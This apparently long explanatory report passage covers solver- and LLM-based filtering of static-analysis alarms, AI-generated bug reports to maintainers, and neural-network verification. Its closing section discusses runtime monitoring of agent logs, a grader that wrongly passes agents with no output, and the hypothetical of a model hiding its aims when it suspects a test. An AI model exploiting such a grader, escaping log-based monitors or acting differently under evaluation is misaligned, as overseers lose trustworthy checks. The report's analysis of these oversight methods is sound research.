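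Eight of the nine losses in the first row happened because the model chose too narrow a range for an input. LLM4PFA also relies mostly on inferred ranges to filter alarms, and it lost real bugs in both of its tests. The narrow ranges helped Eva remove more false alarms, so choosing by the number removed alone would favor the worst of the four versions.

Using the full range of each type kept eight of the nine bugs from being discarded. The three checks caught the faulty harness that had hidden the ninth.

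In the third row, GPT-5.5 received the harness, Eva's results and access to the kernel source, and then decided which alarms to dismiss. It removed four fewer false alarms than Eva and dismissed four real bugs that Eva had flagged. In three of those cases it made a mistake about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it judged the operation safe.

### Why models dismiss real bugs

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, gave 14 models 500 tasks, each consisting of a short C program and a property such as memory safety. Half of the programs violated the property. In one run, the 14 models together missed 1,069 violations and reported 148 that did not exist, a ratio of about seven to one.

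Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the missed violations by cause. In 44 per cent of them, the model had overlooked the input or path that triggers the fault. In another 27 per cent, it had identified the fault and then argued that it was harmless. One of the programs contains this loop, in which `x` is an unsigned 32-bit number:

```
while (x != 0) x = x - 2;
```

If `x` is odd, it wraps from 1 to 2³² − 1 and stays odd, so the loop never ends. Mistral Large 3's answer included the wraparound, but its conclusion was that `x` would still reach zero eventually.

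The seven-to-one ratio combines results from very different models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 98 per cent of the correct programs and 92 per cent of the violations, while GPT-OSS-20B made both kinds of mistake about equally often. The models ran without extended reasoning, and enabling it might change the balance. Program length also mattered. Even Opus 4.7 found only 78 per cent of the violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines.

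Some models have the opposite bias. In *Trusting the Tool*, published in October 2026, a DeepSeek model with reasoning enabled found 78 per cent of vulnerable functions but cleared only 36 per cent of the repaired versions. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should therefore measure its bias with the prompt and the kind of code they will use in practice.

*Trusting the Tool* mainly examines how models treat evidence from other tools, which matters for any filter that passes a solver's result to a model. The study added notes in the style of a static analyser to pairs of C and C++ functions, each with one vulnerable and one repaired version. Some notes were deliberately false. A false assurance claimed that a missing check existed, and a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing.

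The model deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but only 64 per cent when given false assurances. When given false alarms, it looked for the supposedly missing check, found it, and cleared 79 per cent of the repaired functions instead of 67 per cent. In a follow-up with seven new models, false assurances significantly reduced detection of vulnerable functions in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy.

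A wrong "unsatisfiable" result falsely implies that there is no bug to find. If a filter passes it to a model for a final decision, the model may well accept it without checking the encoding.

Models can check assurances when a prompt asks them to. In separate calls for this purpose, deepseek-chat refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. When the audit prompt showed it the refuted claims, its detection rate under false assurances rose from 54 to 66 per cent on 300 new pairs. A second model improved by half as much, which could have been chance. The separate calls also rejected 45 per cent of the true warnings about missing guarantees, which makes them a poor basis for dismissing alarms, though they are still a reasonable way to question assurances.

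Evaluations that focus on how many false alarms are removed can miss the loss of real bugs. In *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), the best coding agent reduced the false positive rate on the OWASP Benchmark from 98.3 to 6.3 per cent. The study leaves minimising the loss of real findings to future work.

### How many reviews a bug is worth

Whether to use a cautious or an aggressive filter depends on how the harm of losing a real bug compares with the effort of reviewing a finding. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT left 98 findings to review and BugLens left 59. EVIDENT therefore required 39 more reviews but kept 14 more bugs, or about 2.8 extra reviews per additional bug.

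Du and colleagues found that each review at Tencent took 10 to 20 minutes. At that rate, finding each extra bug takes 28 to 56 minutes of review. A memory error in a kernel driver is usually worth an hour of somebody's time, so EVIDENT is the better choice here. Running it hardly changes this, since each warning costs about 50 cents for the language model and takes about 10 minutes of computing.

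The result depends heavily on how common real bugs are. Let p be the share of incoming findings that are real. Let d be the difference between the shares of false alarms that the two filters remove, and b the difference between the shares of bugs that they lose. The number of extra reviews for each extra bug is then:

1 + (d / b) × (1 − p) / p

For EVIDENT and BugLens, d is 25/160 and b is 14/40. In the test, p was 20 per cent, which gives 2.8 reviews per bug. If only one finding in ten were real, this would rise to 5 reviews, and if one in a hundred were real, to 45. Those 45 reviews would take 7.5 to 15 hours, and a team with little at stake might reasonably prefer the aggressive filter. The calculation assumes that both filters perform equally well on the new findings and that reviewers recognise every real bug they see. If they recognise only half, the number of reviews per bug doubles.

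In Tencent's own review process, a developer reviews each alarm first, and a second person re-examines those the developer considers false. If the reviewers cannot reach a conclusion, more senior reviewers take over. Du and colleagues say a company would expect a filter to keep 90 per cent of real bugs. LLM4PFA kept fewer than that with every model, so they suggest using such a filter to replace one round of human review rather than relying on it alone. They excluded alarms whose status remained uncertain from their test set, so their results do not show how the filters would handle the cases that people found hardest.

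Explanations written by a model cut the average review time at Tencent from about 10 minutes to 3. Reviewers would therefore get through a cautious filter's longer list much faster. However, Du and colleagues give no error rate for the faster reviews, and a reviewer who relies on a convincing but wrong explanation may dismiss a real bug.

A team can also use the model's classifications to sort the findings that a cautious filter keeps, so that reviewers start with those labeled real. If the model labels a real bug a false alarm, reviewers still find it later, provided they reach the end of the list.

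### What zero losses in 40 can establish

EVIDENT lost none of the 40 real bugs in its test, which rules out loss rates above roughly 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If a filter loses a share q of all real bugs, the probability that it keeps 40 in a row is (1 − q)⁴⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 7.2 per cent. A filter that loses one bug in 20 could therefore still pass the test. To bring the limit below 1 per cent, a filter would have to keep 299 bugs in a row.

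All four models received the same 40 bugs, so their results are not 160 independent trials. The calculation also treats these bugs as a random sample of those the filter will process later, but 39 of the 40 came from a single detector run on two groups of drivers. Li and colleagues had also debugged their three checks on the same 200 warnings, although with harnesses from a model they did not use in the final test.

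Li and colleagues state that the checks do not prove that a harness preserves every relevant behaviour. The input range check covers individual numbers but not complicated relations between them. The path check shows that the analyser can reach each reported place, but not that a single run visits them in order or carries the value along. The model still chooses the objects, so a harness might pass all three checks and leave out an arrangement of objects that triggers the bug. Li and colleagues assume that the model is trying to do the task and do not consider deliberate attempts to get around the checks.

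An EVIDENT verdict also applies to only one build of the program. In the test, one false alarm described a bug that was impossible only because the kernel's settings disabled a feature. If a developer enables that feature later, the filter has to examine the warning again, so it should store the build settings with every discarded warning.

A team can estimate how many real bugs the filter discards on its own code by reviewing a random sample of the discards. If a sample of 100 contains no real bugs, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the share of bugs among all discards, provided the reviewers missed none.

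## What remains open about a bug after the solver has answered

When the solver answers "satisfiable", the filter keeps the finding, and somebody has to decide what to do with it. Suppose line 5 of the C fragment from the first section is changed to `if (n < 8)`. If `read_number` returns 0, the program writes through the null pointer `buf` on line 6, but much more is needed to prove a vulnerability.

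The real program may never receive a 0. `read_number` might read a setting that another program has already checked. In that case, the formula would allow 0 only because that check is outside the code the tool analyzed.

Even if 0 can occur, an attacker may have no way to supply it. A stranger can crash a server if the number arrives in a network packet, but someone who types the number into a program they are running can crash only their own copy.

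To be a bug, the behaviour also has to break a rule that somebody intended. Nobody wants a write through a null pointer, but many reports concern behaviour that the developers chose. If a library is documented as requiring non-null pointers, a crash on a null pointer is the caller's mistake.

It also remains open whether the bug matters, which depends on how people use the program. A crash that would only be a nuisance in a photo viewer is an emergency in a hospital monitor.

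The next table sorts some common claims by how much a path check contributes.

| Claim | Path check | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| "Line 6 can run while `buf` is NULL" | settles it if no path is feasible | a test run, if a path is feasible |
| "A crafted packet overflows this buffer" | narrows it: rules it out or proposes a length | evidence that the packet sets the length |
| "The log can contain a password" | narrows it: shows whether a route exists | a list of values that count as secret |
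| "Any user can delete another user's invoices" | cannot touch it | a rule about who may delete what |
| "This function should reject empty names" | cannot touch it | the documentation or the developers' decision |
| "The severity is high" | cannot touch it | knowledge of how people use the program |

A solver cannot detect missing authorisation on its own because the faulty program never enters an error state. The code runs as written and deletes the invoice specified in the request. The solver cannot supply the rule that only the owner may delete an invoice, but if someone writes it down, a tool can add the error condition "the requester is not the owner" and use the solver to look for a path to the deletion that satisfies it.

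### What false alarms in real projects get wrong

The best figures on how often an infeasible path is the main problem with a false alarm come from *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, the study that retested RepoAudit. Li and colleagues (not the team behind EVIDENT) ran five specialised tools based on language models, two general coding agents and four conventional analysers on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects. They sampled 6,442 warnings, and OpenAI's agent Codex inspected each one with access to the project's code and classified 5,896 (92 per cent) as false.

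Two of the researchers compiled a list of causes by examining 355 warnings themselves, which took more than 150 hours. Codex then used this list to assign one main cause to each false alarm. Its choice was right in 88 per cent of the 425 cases that people checked.

| Main cause | False alarms | Share | Could a feasibility check remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misjudged what a line does, such as treating a harmless call as dangerous | 3,734 | 63.3% | no |
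| It missed relevant code in other functions or files | 861 | 14.6% | some, if the formula includes that code |
| It overlooked a guard, a clean-up step or an initialisation | 543 | 9.2% | some, mainly those with guards |
| It followed a route that the control flow does not allow | 401 | 6.8% | yes, often without a solver |
| It ignored contradictory branch conditions or values | 247 | 4.2% | yes |
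| It ignored types or data structures | 76 | 1.3% | some |
| It misunderstood a feature of the programming language | 30 | 0.5% | some |
| It departed from its instructions or from the definition of the bug | 4 | 0.1% | no |

The two rows marked "yes" make up 11 per cent. A feasibility check might remove more than that, because Codex had to assign each alarm the first cause that applied in a fixed order, starting with misjudged lines. An alarm with both a harmless sink and an impossible path counts only in the first row, although a solver could have removed it.

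The totals also depend on which tools raise the most warnings. IRIS, which uses a language model to label sources and sinks for the analyser CodeQL, accounts for 1,640 of the 3,734 misjudged lines when it runs on GPT-4. In one case, it labelled Java's `Map.put`, which stores a value in a table, as a dangerous operation. Values do reach such calls, so a solver would return "satisfiable" and the false alarm would stay.

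Contradictory branch conditions were mostly a problem for conventional tools. CodeQL and the Clang Static Analyzer raised 189 of those 247 alarms. The two general agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, together raised 112 false alarms. Contradictory branch conditions were the main cause of only 3 of these, and another 17 followed an impossible route. A solver may therefore remove few of current agents' false alarms, and a filter for their reports needs good checks of sources, sinks and surrounding code at least as much as it needs a solver.

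The agents also differed greatly from each other. Codex raised 44 warnings, 9 of them false, while Claude Code raised 131, 103 of them false. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to effort, since Codex made about 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code about 21. Codex also labeled the warnings as true or false, including its own, although people checked up to five "true" and five "false" labels for every tool and project.

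Some false alarms depend on conventions that appear nowhere near the reported line. CodeQL raised 6,345 null-pointer warnings in the multimedia project gpac. In 4,827 of them, the function reported to return NULL never does so when developers use it as intended. A formula that assumes nothing about the function's return value would allow NULL, so the solver would find a solution for most of these false alarms too.

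### Running the solver's input

A solver's solution is a good start for a test because it lists the values to try. A tool first has to put these values into a form the program accepts, such as a file, a packet or a command-line argument. It then compiles the program with a memory checker. AddressSanitizer, a common one, checks each memory access and stops the program at the first invalid access. Without this check, a write just past the end of a buffer may go unnoticed. The fault is real if the program stops at the reported sink, but a stop anywhere else means the tool has found a different bug.

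The test should also start where a real user's data enters, so that the input has to pass the program's earlier checks. *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts an input as proof only if it enters at the program's boundary, and does not report a suspected bug if it cannot build such an input. This rule is sensible for a tool that sends reports to busy strangers, but a filter that used it to discard findings would lose real bugs that are hard to trigger.

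Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, provide an example of how much a solver's solution can leave open. They had seven language models answer 500 programming requests each, which gave 3,500 programs. COBALT, the analyser they used, flagged 55.8 per cent of the programs. For 1,055 findings, Z3 supplied a solution, and the paper calls these "formally proven exploitable". A typical finding concerns this line:

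```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

An `int` usually takes 4 bytes. COBALT lets n be any 32-bit number and checks whether 4n can wrap around to something smaller than n. It can when n = 2³⁰ + 1, because 4n is then 2³² + 4, which wraps to 4. The program would then reserve space for one `int` but might write about a billion of them.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula contains no branch conditions and nothing about where n comes from. COBALT looks for a missing guard only by matching patterns. One request was for a function that reads n integers from a file and returns them in an array. This function isn't part of a larger program, so nobody can say whether an attacker could choose n. The formula also assumes 32-bit multiplication. On most current computers, C does this multiplication in 64 bits, so the product does not wrap and the program just requests about four gigabytes.

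Blain and Noiseux picked seven findings and wrote small programs to trigger them. Six succeeded. In the paper's list, four of the six are memory faults: two writes past the end of a buffer, one read outside a buffer and one request for too much memory. Of the other two, one recovered a password from a weak hash and one injected a database query, yet the abstract describes all six as crashes under AddressSanitizer. The seventh program failed because Python blocked it.

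These tests show that some of the 1,055 findings are real, but they cannot be used to estimate how many. If Blain and Noiseux had drawn seven findings at random, six successes would be consistent with any true rate from 42 to more than 99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But they selected the cases and wrote the test programs themselves, so even that range does not apply. A random sample of 100 findings would have narrowed the estimate to within about ten percentage points.

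The same gap affects their comparison with other tools. Six established tools did not report 88 of 90 findings for which Z3 had a solution, and Blain and Noiseux conclude that such tools cannot detect this kind of overflow. That may be true, or some of those lines may be harmless. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because it treats COBALT's findings as correct. Blain and Noiseux also founded Cobalt AI, so an independent test would be valuable.

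### Assumptions that a fuzzer can break

Code-Augur can also test some judgements that code is safe. Whenever its language model judges code secure, the model has to write its reason into the program as an assertion, a condition that stops the program if it is false. A fuzzer then tries to make the assertion fail by running the program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and keeping the ones that reach something new.

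Luo and colleagues illustrate this with Little CMS, a library that converts colours. An image's pixel format and its colour space should have the same number of channels, but the function that appears to check this accepts a wildcard format without comparing anything. A crafted colour profile can therefore declare 13 channels for a colour space that has one, and much later the library reads 13 values from a 4-byte buffer.

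A model that reads the check may conclude that the two numbers always agree. In Code-Augur, it would add an assertion to that effect:

```
fmt.channels == cs.channels
```

The fuzzer can violate this assertion as soon as the library accepts the profile, which is easier than finding an input that triggers the invalid read. For many numerical assertions, Code-Augur also gives the fuzzer a measure of how close each run came to a violation, so the fuzzer can keep the inputs that get closer.

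When an assertion fails, the language model inspects the input and the program's state. It then either pursues a possible bug or decides that the behaviour is harmless and corrects the assertion. The second outcome is risky because a model that wrongly dismisses a violation also weakens the assertion that exposed it.

*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on Code-Augur, argues that fuzzing suits checking a model's assertions about code better than a solver does. Large programs parse complicated files and call outside libraries, which is difficult to translate into logic, but a fuzzer only has to run the program. An assertion that survives fuzzing is still unproved, since the fuzzer may have missed an input that violates it. The commentary also warns that if the model misunderstands the code, its assertions will contain the same misunderstanding.

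Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Claude Code on two collections of projects with known vulnerabilities, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Code-Augur found 41 of the 63 known vulnerabilities and Claude Code found 42. Code-Augur also found 76 bugs that were not among those 63, while Claude Code found 38. But 37 of Code-Augur's 76 came from four versions of the same GPS program, gpsd, so some bugs may have been counted more than once. An audit cost about $45 on average with Code-Augur and $16 with Claude Code.

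Code-Augur found 117 bugs in this test. The fuzzer exposed 45 of them by breaking an assertion, the model found 54 by reading the code, and 18 were ordinary crashes during fuzzing.

In a separate search, Code-Augur found 22 new vulnerabilities in seven open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed or confirmed 16. Some of them cause no crash. For instance, the network tool chisel checks a requested address against patterns of permitted addresses but accepts a match anywhere in it, so a pattern meant for one address can also allow longer ones that contain it. A memory checker would not detect this. Luo and colleagues read the code behind every candidate and judged whether its behaviour went against the developers' intentions, which neither a solver nor a fuzzer could do.

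It can be hard to get the rule itself right, as the history of gpsd shows. Code-Augur's model assumed a rule that the number of visible satellites never exceeds 184, the size of an array. More than ten drivers copied the satellite count from incoming packets, so a false packet could break the rule and make the program run past the end of the array. The developers first limited the count in one function that used the array, and later in the drivers. Four months later, they discovered that one legitimate type of receiver can report up to 230 satellites, so counts above 184 could be valid and the array had always been too small.

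### What maintainers make of the reports

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, publishes unusually detailed figures on the reports his project receives. In *Daniel's week* of December 13, 2025, he described two of that week's six reports as "clearly just AI slop". By May 2026, the quality was "way higher than ever before", according to a post of his quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026), and more than one report arrived per day.

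Most of these reports still do not describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, discusses five findings listed as "confirmed" in a report by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. The curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the last was an ordinary bug. In June, a security engineer working with OpenAI reported 22 issues, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026 lists one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

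The largest batch came in November 2026 from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks open-source projects. It sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with inputs or programs to reproduce them. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| "Just a bug" | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

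The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports described real problems. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Many describe problems that no user has ever run into.

The line between a bug and a vulnerability is partly a policy choice. The curl team has been raising its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it would have accepted more of the 45 in earlier years. It also reversed one of its own decisions in April, reclassifying a confirmed vulnerability as a bug (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, April 18, 2026).

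The team also complains about the work that reports create. The reports are far too long, even when the problem is simple, and although some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, more often a person had to write the fix. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, says that curl no longer answers vulnerability reports sent by email, because the team cannot keep track of them or easily publish them afterwards. In July, the team accepted no vulnerability reports so that its members could recover. It now opens many reports to the public early and asks outsiders to help assess them, write fixes and check the advisories. Anyone who forwards findings from a filter could reduce this work by stating briefly which input triggers the fault and who can supply that input, and by letting the maintainers judge the severity.

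Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for its wider search for vulnerabilities in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, they stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

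The firms judged 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be valid. This rate cannot be applied to all the candidates, because Anthropic sends the most severe ones for review first. "Valid" also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code rarely runs. By a similar standard, about 91 per cent of the 45 curl reports would count as valid, although curl accepted only 11 per cent as vulnerabilities.

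Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings directly to maintainers without a review, and notes that these may contain false positives. Some findings were also duplicates. The number of reported findings was lower in November than in October, mainly because Anthropic discovered that many duplicated its own earlier findings (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. In May, its dashboard listed 97 patches for 1,596 reported findings (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The patched share has since risen from 6 to 12 per cent. Unpatched reports are not necessarily wrong, since maintainers need time to read them and write fixes. At curl, eleven of the problems from the November batch were still pending when Stenberg wrote his post.

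## Which claims about AI systems can be given to a solver

Some claims about AI systems are bug reports about ordinary code, while others are about a model's goals or tendencies. A solver can help only if the claim meets the same four requirements as a bug report. The table applies these requirements to four claims.

| Claim | What defines the semantics | Property | Inputs and surroundings | Size |
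|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The grader passes when the output file is missing" | the programming language | the grader returns "true" | a missing file | small |
| "The agent wrote outside its folder" | the format of the log | a written path lies outside the folder | one recorded run | small |
| "A slight change to this image changes its label" | the network's arithmetic | another label scores higher | all images within a fixed distance | large but often solvable |
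| "The model hides its aims when it suspects a test" | the network's arithmetic | no usable definition | no clear limits | far too large |

### Code around the model

Suppose a language model reviews this invented Python grader, which scores the work of an AI agent, and reports that it passes agents that produce no output:

```
1  def grade(path, expected):
2      errors = []
3      if os.path.exists(path):
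4          errors = compare(path, expected)
5      return len(errors) == 0
```

This is a path claim like those in the earlier sections. If the file is missing, execution skips line 4, so `errors` is still the empty list from line 2 and line 5 returns `True`. The path condition has a solution, and running the grader without a file confirms the bug.

The same goes for claims about login checks, sandboxes and output filters, whether or not an AI system interacts with the code. But the bug in the grader does not show that any agent has exploited it, because that claim is about the agent's actions.

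### Rules over recorded actions

If a system logs every file an agent writes, checking whether the agent wrote outside its folder doesn't require a solver, because the log contains the actual values. A short program can resolve each path and check that it starts with `/work/`. It has to resolve the paths first because `/work/../etc/hosts` starts with `/work/` but refers to `/etc/hosts`.

Other rules concern the order of actions. Researchers often write them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which forbids access to data at any step where the agent is not authenticated. Another of its rules, G(tool_call ⇒ X verify_output), requires a check immediately after every tool call.

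Many rules also have to keep track of individual objects. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the model rule is that an irreversible action on an object requires an earlier approval for that same object. This invented log breaks it:

```
1  approve  invoice 17
2  delete   invoice 17
3  delete   invoice 18
```

A cruder rule, that some approval must come before any deletion, would miss the problem on line 3.

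*AgentLTL* (2026) presents a tool that scores logs against such rules with a fixed calculation, so it needs no language model as a judge. In one example, two runs of an agent that answers questions about code start from the same prompt and reach the same correct answer by different steps, so a test of the answers alone would give both runs the same result.

A system can also apply the rules before each action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes one that allows a tool call only if the log would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If the language model fails to produce such a call after a fixed number of attempts, the system issues an error call instead. The proof shows, one call at a time, that a log that complies before a call also complies after it. This proof relies on the code that checks the calls, so it holds even if the model behaves badly.

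These guarantees cover only what the log records. If an agent starts a second program and that program writes the file, a log of the agent's own writes will show no violation. Some events also need interpretation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which applies temporal rules to conversations after turning each message into true-or-false statements. A mistake in that translation is as harmful as a wrongly encoded branch condition. According to the survey, simple temporal logic also cannot express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window, because that takes arithmetic.

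### A neural network as a formula

A log covers only the runs that took place. To cover runs that have not happened, a tool has to reason about the network itself. A trained network is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, so its semantics are as exact as those of a C program. Most of the operations multiply by constants and add, which solvers handle easily. The hard part is the units in between. A common type, the ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. With z for its input, h for its output and ∨ for "or", the encoding is:

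(z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ h = 0)

A ReLU is therefore an `if` statement, and choosing a case for every unit is like choosing a path through a program. Here is a network with one input x, two units and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(1 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The claim is that y is at least 1 for every x from −2 to 2. As with a bug report, the formula describes the violation, so it combines the network's equations with −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 and y < 1. Two units give four cases:

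| h₁ | h₂ | Values of x | y | Can y be below 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 − x | 0 to 1 | x + (1 − x) = 1 | no |
| x | 0 | above 1, up to 2 | x | no |
| 0 | 1 − x | −2 up to, but not including, 0 | 1 − x | no |
| 0 | 0 | below 0 and above 1 | none | no such x |

No case allows a violation, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the claim holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the claim had been that y never exceeds 2.5, the third row would have contained the counterexample x = −2, y = 3.

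Each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units give about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces the work by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Between splits, it uses an extension of the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but networks can encode any Boolean formula, so a method that solved every network question quickly would also solve every Boolean satisfiability problem quickly, which no known method can do.

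To encode a formula, let a, b and c be inputs that are 0 for "false" and 1 for "true". The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition a ∨ b ∨ ¬c is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit for each condition, the outputs sum to the number of false conditions, so the formula has a solution exactly when that sum can be 0. Fractional inputs such as 0.5 would break this equivalence, but the property can exclude them because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

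#### What current solvers can do

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, with five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One property they checked is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a certain value. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

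Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools now solve all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The network violates the property in 47 of them.

Much of this progress comes from better bounds. In the two-unit network, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 3, so y lies between 0 and 5, a range too wide to prove the claim. But a ReLU's output is never smaller than its input, so h₁ ≥ x and h₂ ≥ 1 − x. Adding these gives y ≥ 1 without splitting into cases. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds of this kind through the network and splits units where the bounds are too loose. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. The table shows some of its results.

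| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| A classifier for small images | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all with counterexamples |

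The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is large, but some of the questions about it allow changes to only one pixel. The transformers, which share their basic design with language models, are far smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The questions about them are also unusually hard, because those that a simple method could prove were removed.

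Another tool, ACT, is listed as proving all 200 transformer questions. This is hard to check because the proposers also removed questions where an attack could find a counterexample, so a wrong "proved" answer might go unnoticed. On other problems, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They penalised 94 from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. They hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

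Rounding also causes problems, because many of these tools reason about exact real numbers while a computer rounds after each operation. The mismatch is similar to the one between Z3's integers and C's. The organisers therefore run every proposed counterexample through a reference program, and if it works only with a small tolerance, they don't let it overrule another tool's proof. They acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still depend on how the network is run.

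### Proofs about what a network has learned

The image questions are about whether a network's answer stays the same near one example. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all inputs.

The obvious way to prove the claim is to run the network on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. Checking them all is feasible, but the total grows quickly as more numbers are added. Knowing how the network works can shorten the proof. For example, if the network gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number with the most weight, a proof might compare the weights for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers and bound the effect of everything else.

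Gross and colleagues found that better understanding led to shorter proofs, and that more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. A bound can therefore also be used to test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses this use in detail and cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". A network's weights never match an explanation exactly, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof could use. The proof has to assume the worst case for all of them at once, so the bound weakens as they accumulate. The study used single-layer transformers that lacked some standard components of language models.

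*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a related approach to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It proves that certain findings about which parts of a text the model attends to hold for all small changes to the numbers that represent the text, not just for the text a researcher tried. The proofs cover attention in the first two layers on a handful of texts, but not the model's final output.

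Tegmark describes another route in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool analyzes a network that has learned to add, and writes a Python program for the algorithm the network appears to use. Researchers then prove in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that this algorithm adds any two numbers correctly. The proof applies to the network only if someone also proves that the network and the algorithm always give the same output.

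Among the competition's problems, claims about the sentence classifiers come closest to claims about a chatbot. Some of the classifiers' training data concern people asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network sorts these lists into two classes. The proposers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The solver checks whether the network assigns every point in the box to the right class. The result is exact for the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it.

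### Trying to encode "hides its aims"

Now take the claim that a model hides its aims when it suspects a test. The model's weights define an exact function from a text to the probabilities of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the surrounding program defines how the system picks one. The semantics are therefore available. The rest of the formula would have to look something like this, where s is a situation and D the set of situations under consideration:

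s ∈ D ∧ suspects_test(s) ∧ hides_aims(s)

Nobody has a definition of the predicate `hides_aims` that a solver could use. Such a definition would have to identify the model's aims and compare them with what the model says. Comparing two runs of the model would not avoid this problem. The competition's new specification format allows a property to refer to the same network twice, so a tool could search for a prompt to which the model responds differently when "This is a test" is added. It would easily find one, because the extra words almost always change the probabilities a little, and a model that politely acknowledges the test also responds differently. The formula would still need a definition of hiding to exclude these harmless differences.

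Researchers could define `suspects_test` as the output of a small classifier trained to recognise suspicion from the model's internal activity. The solver would then have an exact predicate, but the solver's results would be about the classifier's output, which might not track suspicion.

"Hides" also describes a tendency. A solver could at best find one situation in which the model hides something, and that situation might never occur in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that safety becomes a matter of probability for agents that act partly at random. The formula would therefore also need a probability for each situation.

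A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every text in the set of texts a claim covers. A more structured set, such as a template with a few blanks, is easier to handle, but a proof would then apply only to texts that fit the template.

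Checking a claim about a long task requires a description of **the model's surroundings**, because what the model reads depends on what it wrote earlier and on how people and tools responded. Allowing every possible response leaves out no real conversation, but it lets the solver choose absurd ones, much as the unknown truth value for `ready(n)` let it choose an impossible run. Allowing only plausible responses may leave out the one that triggers the behaviour.

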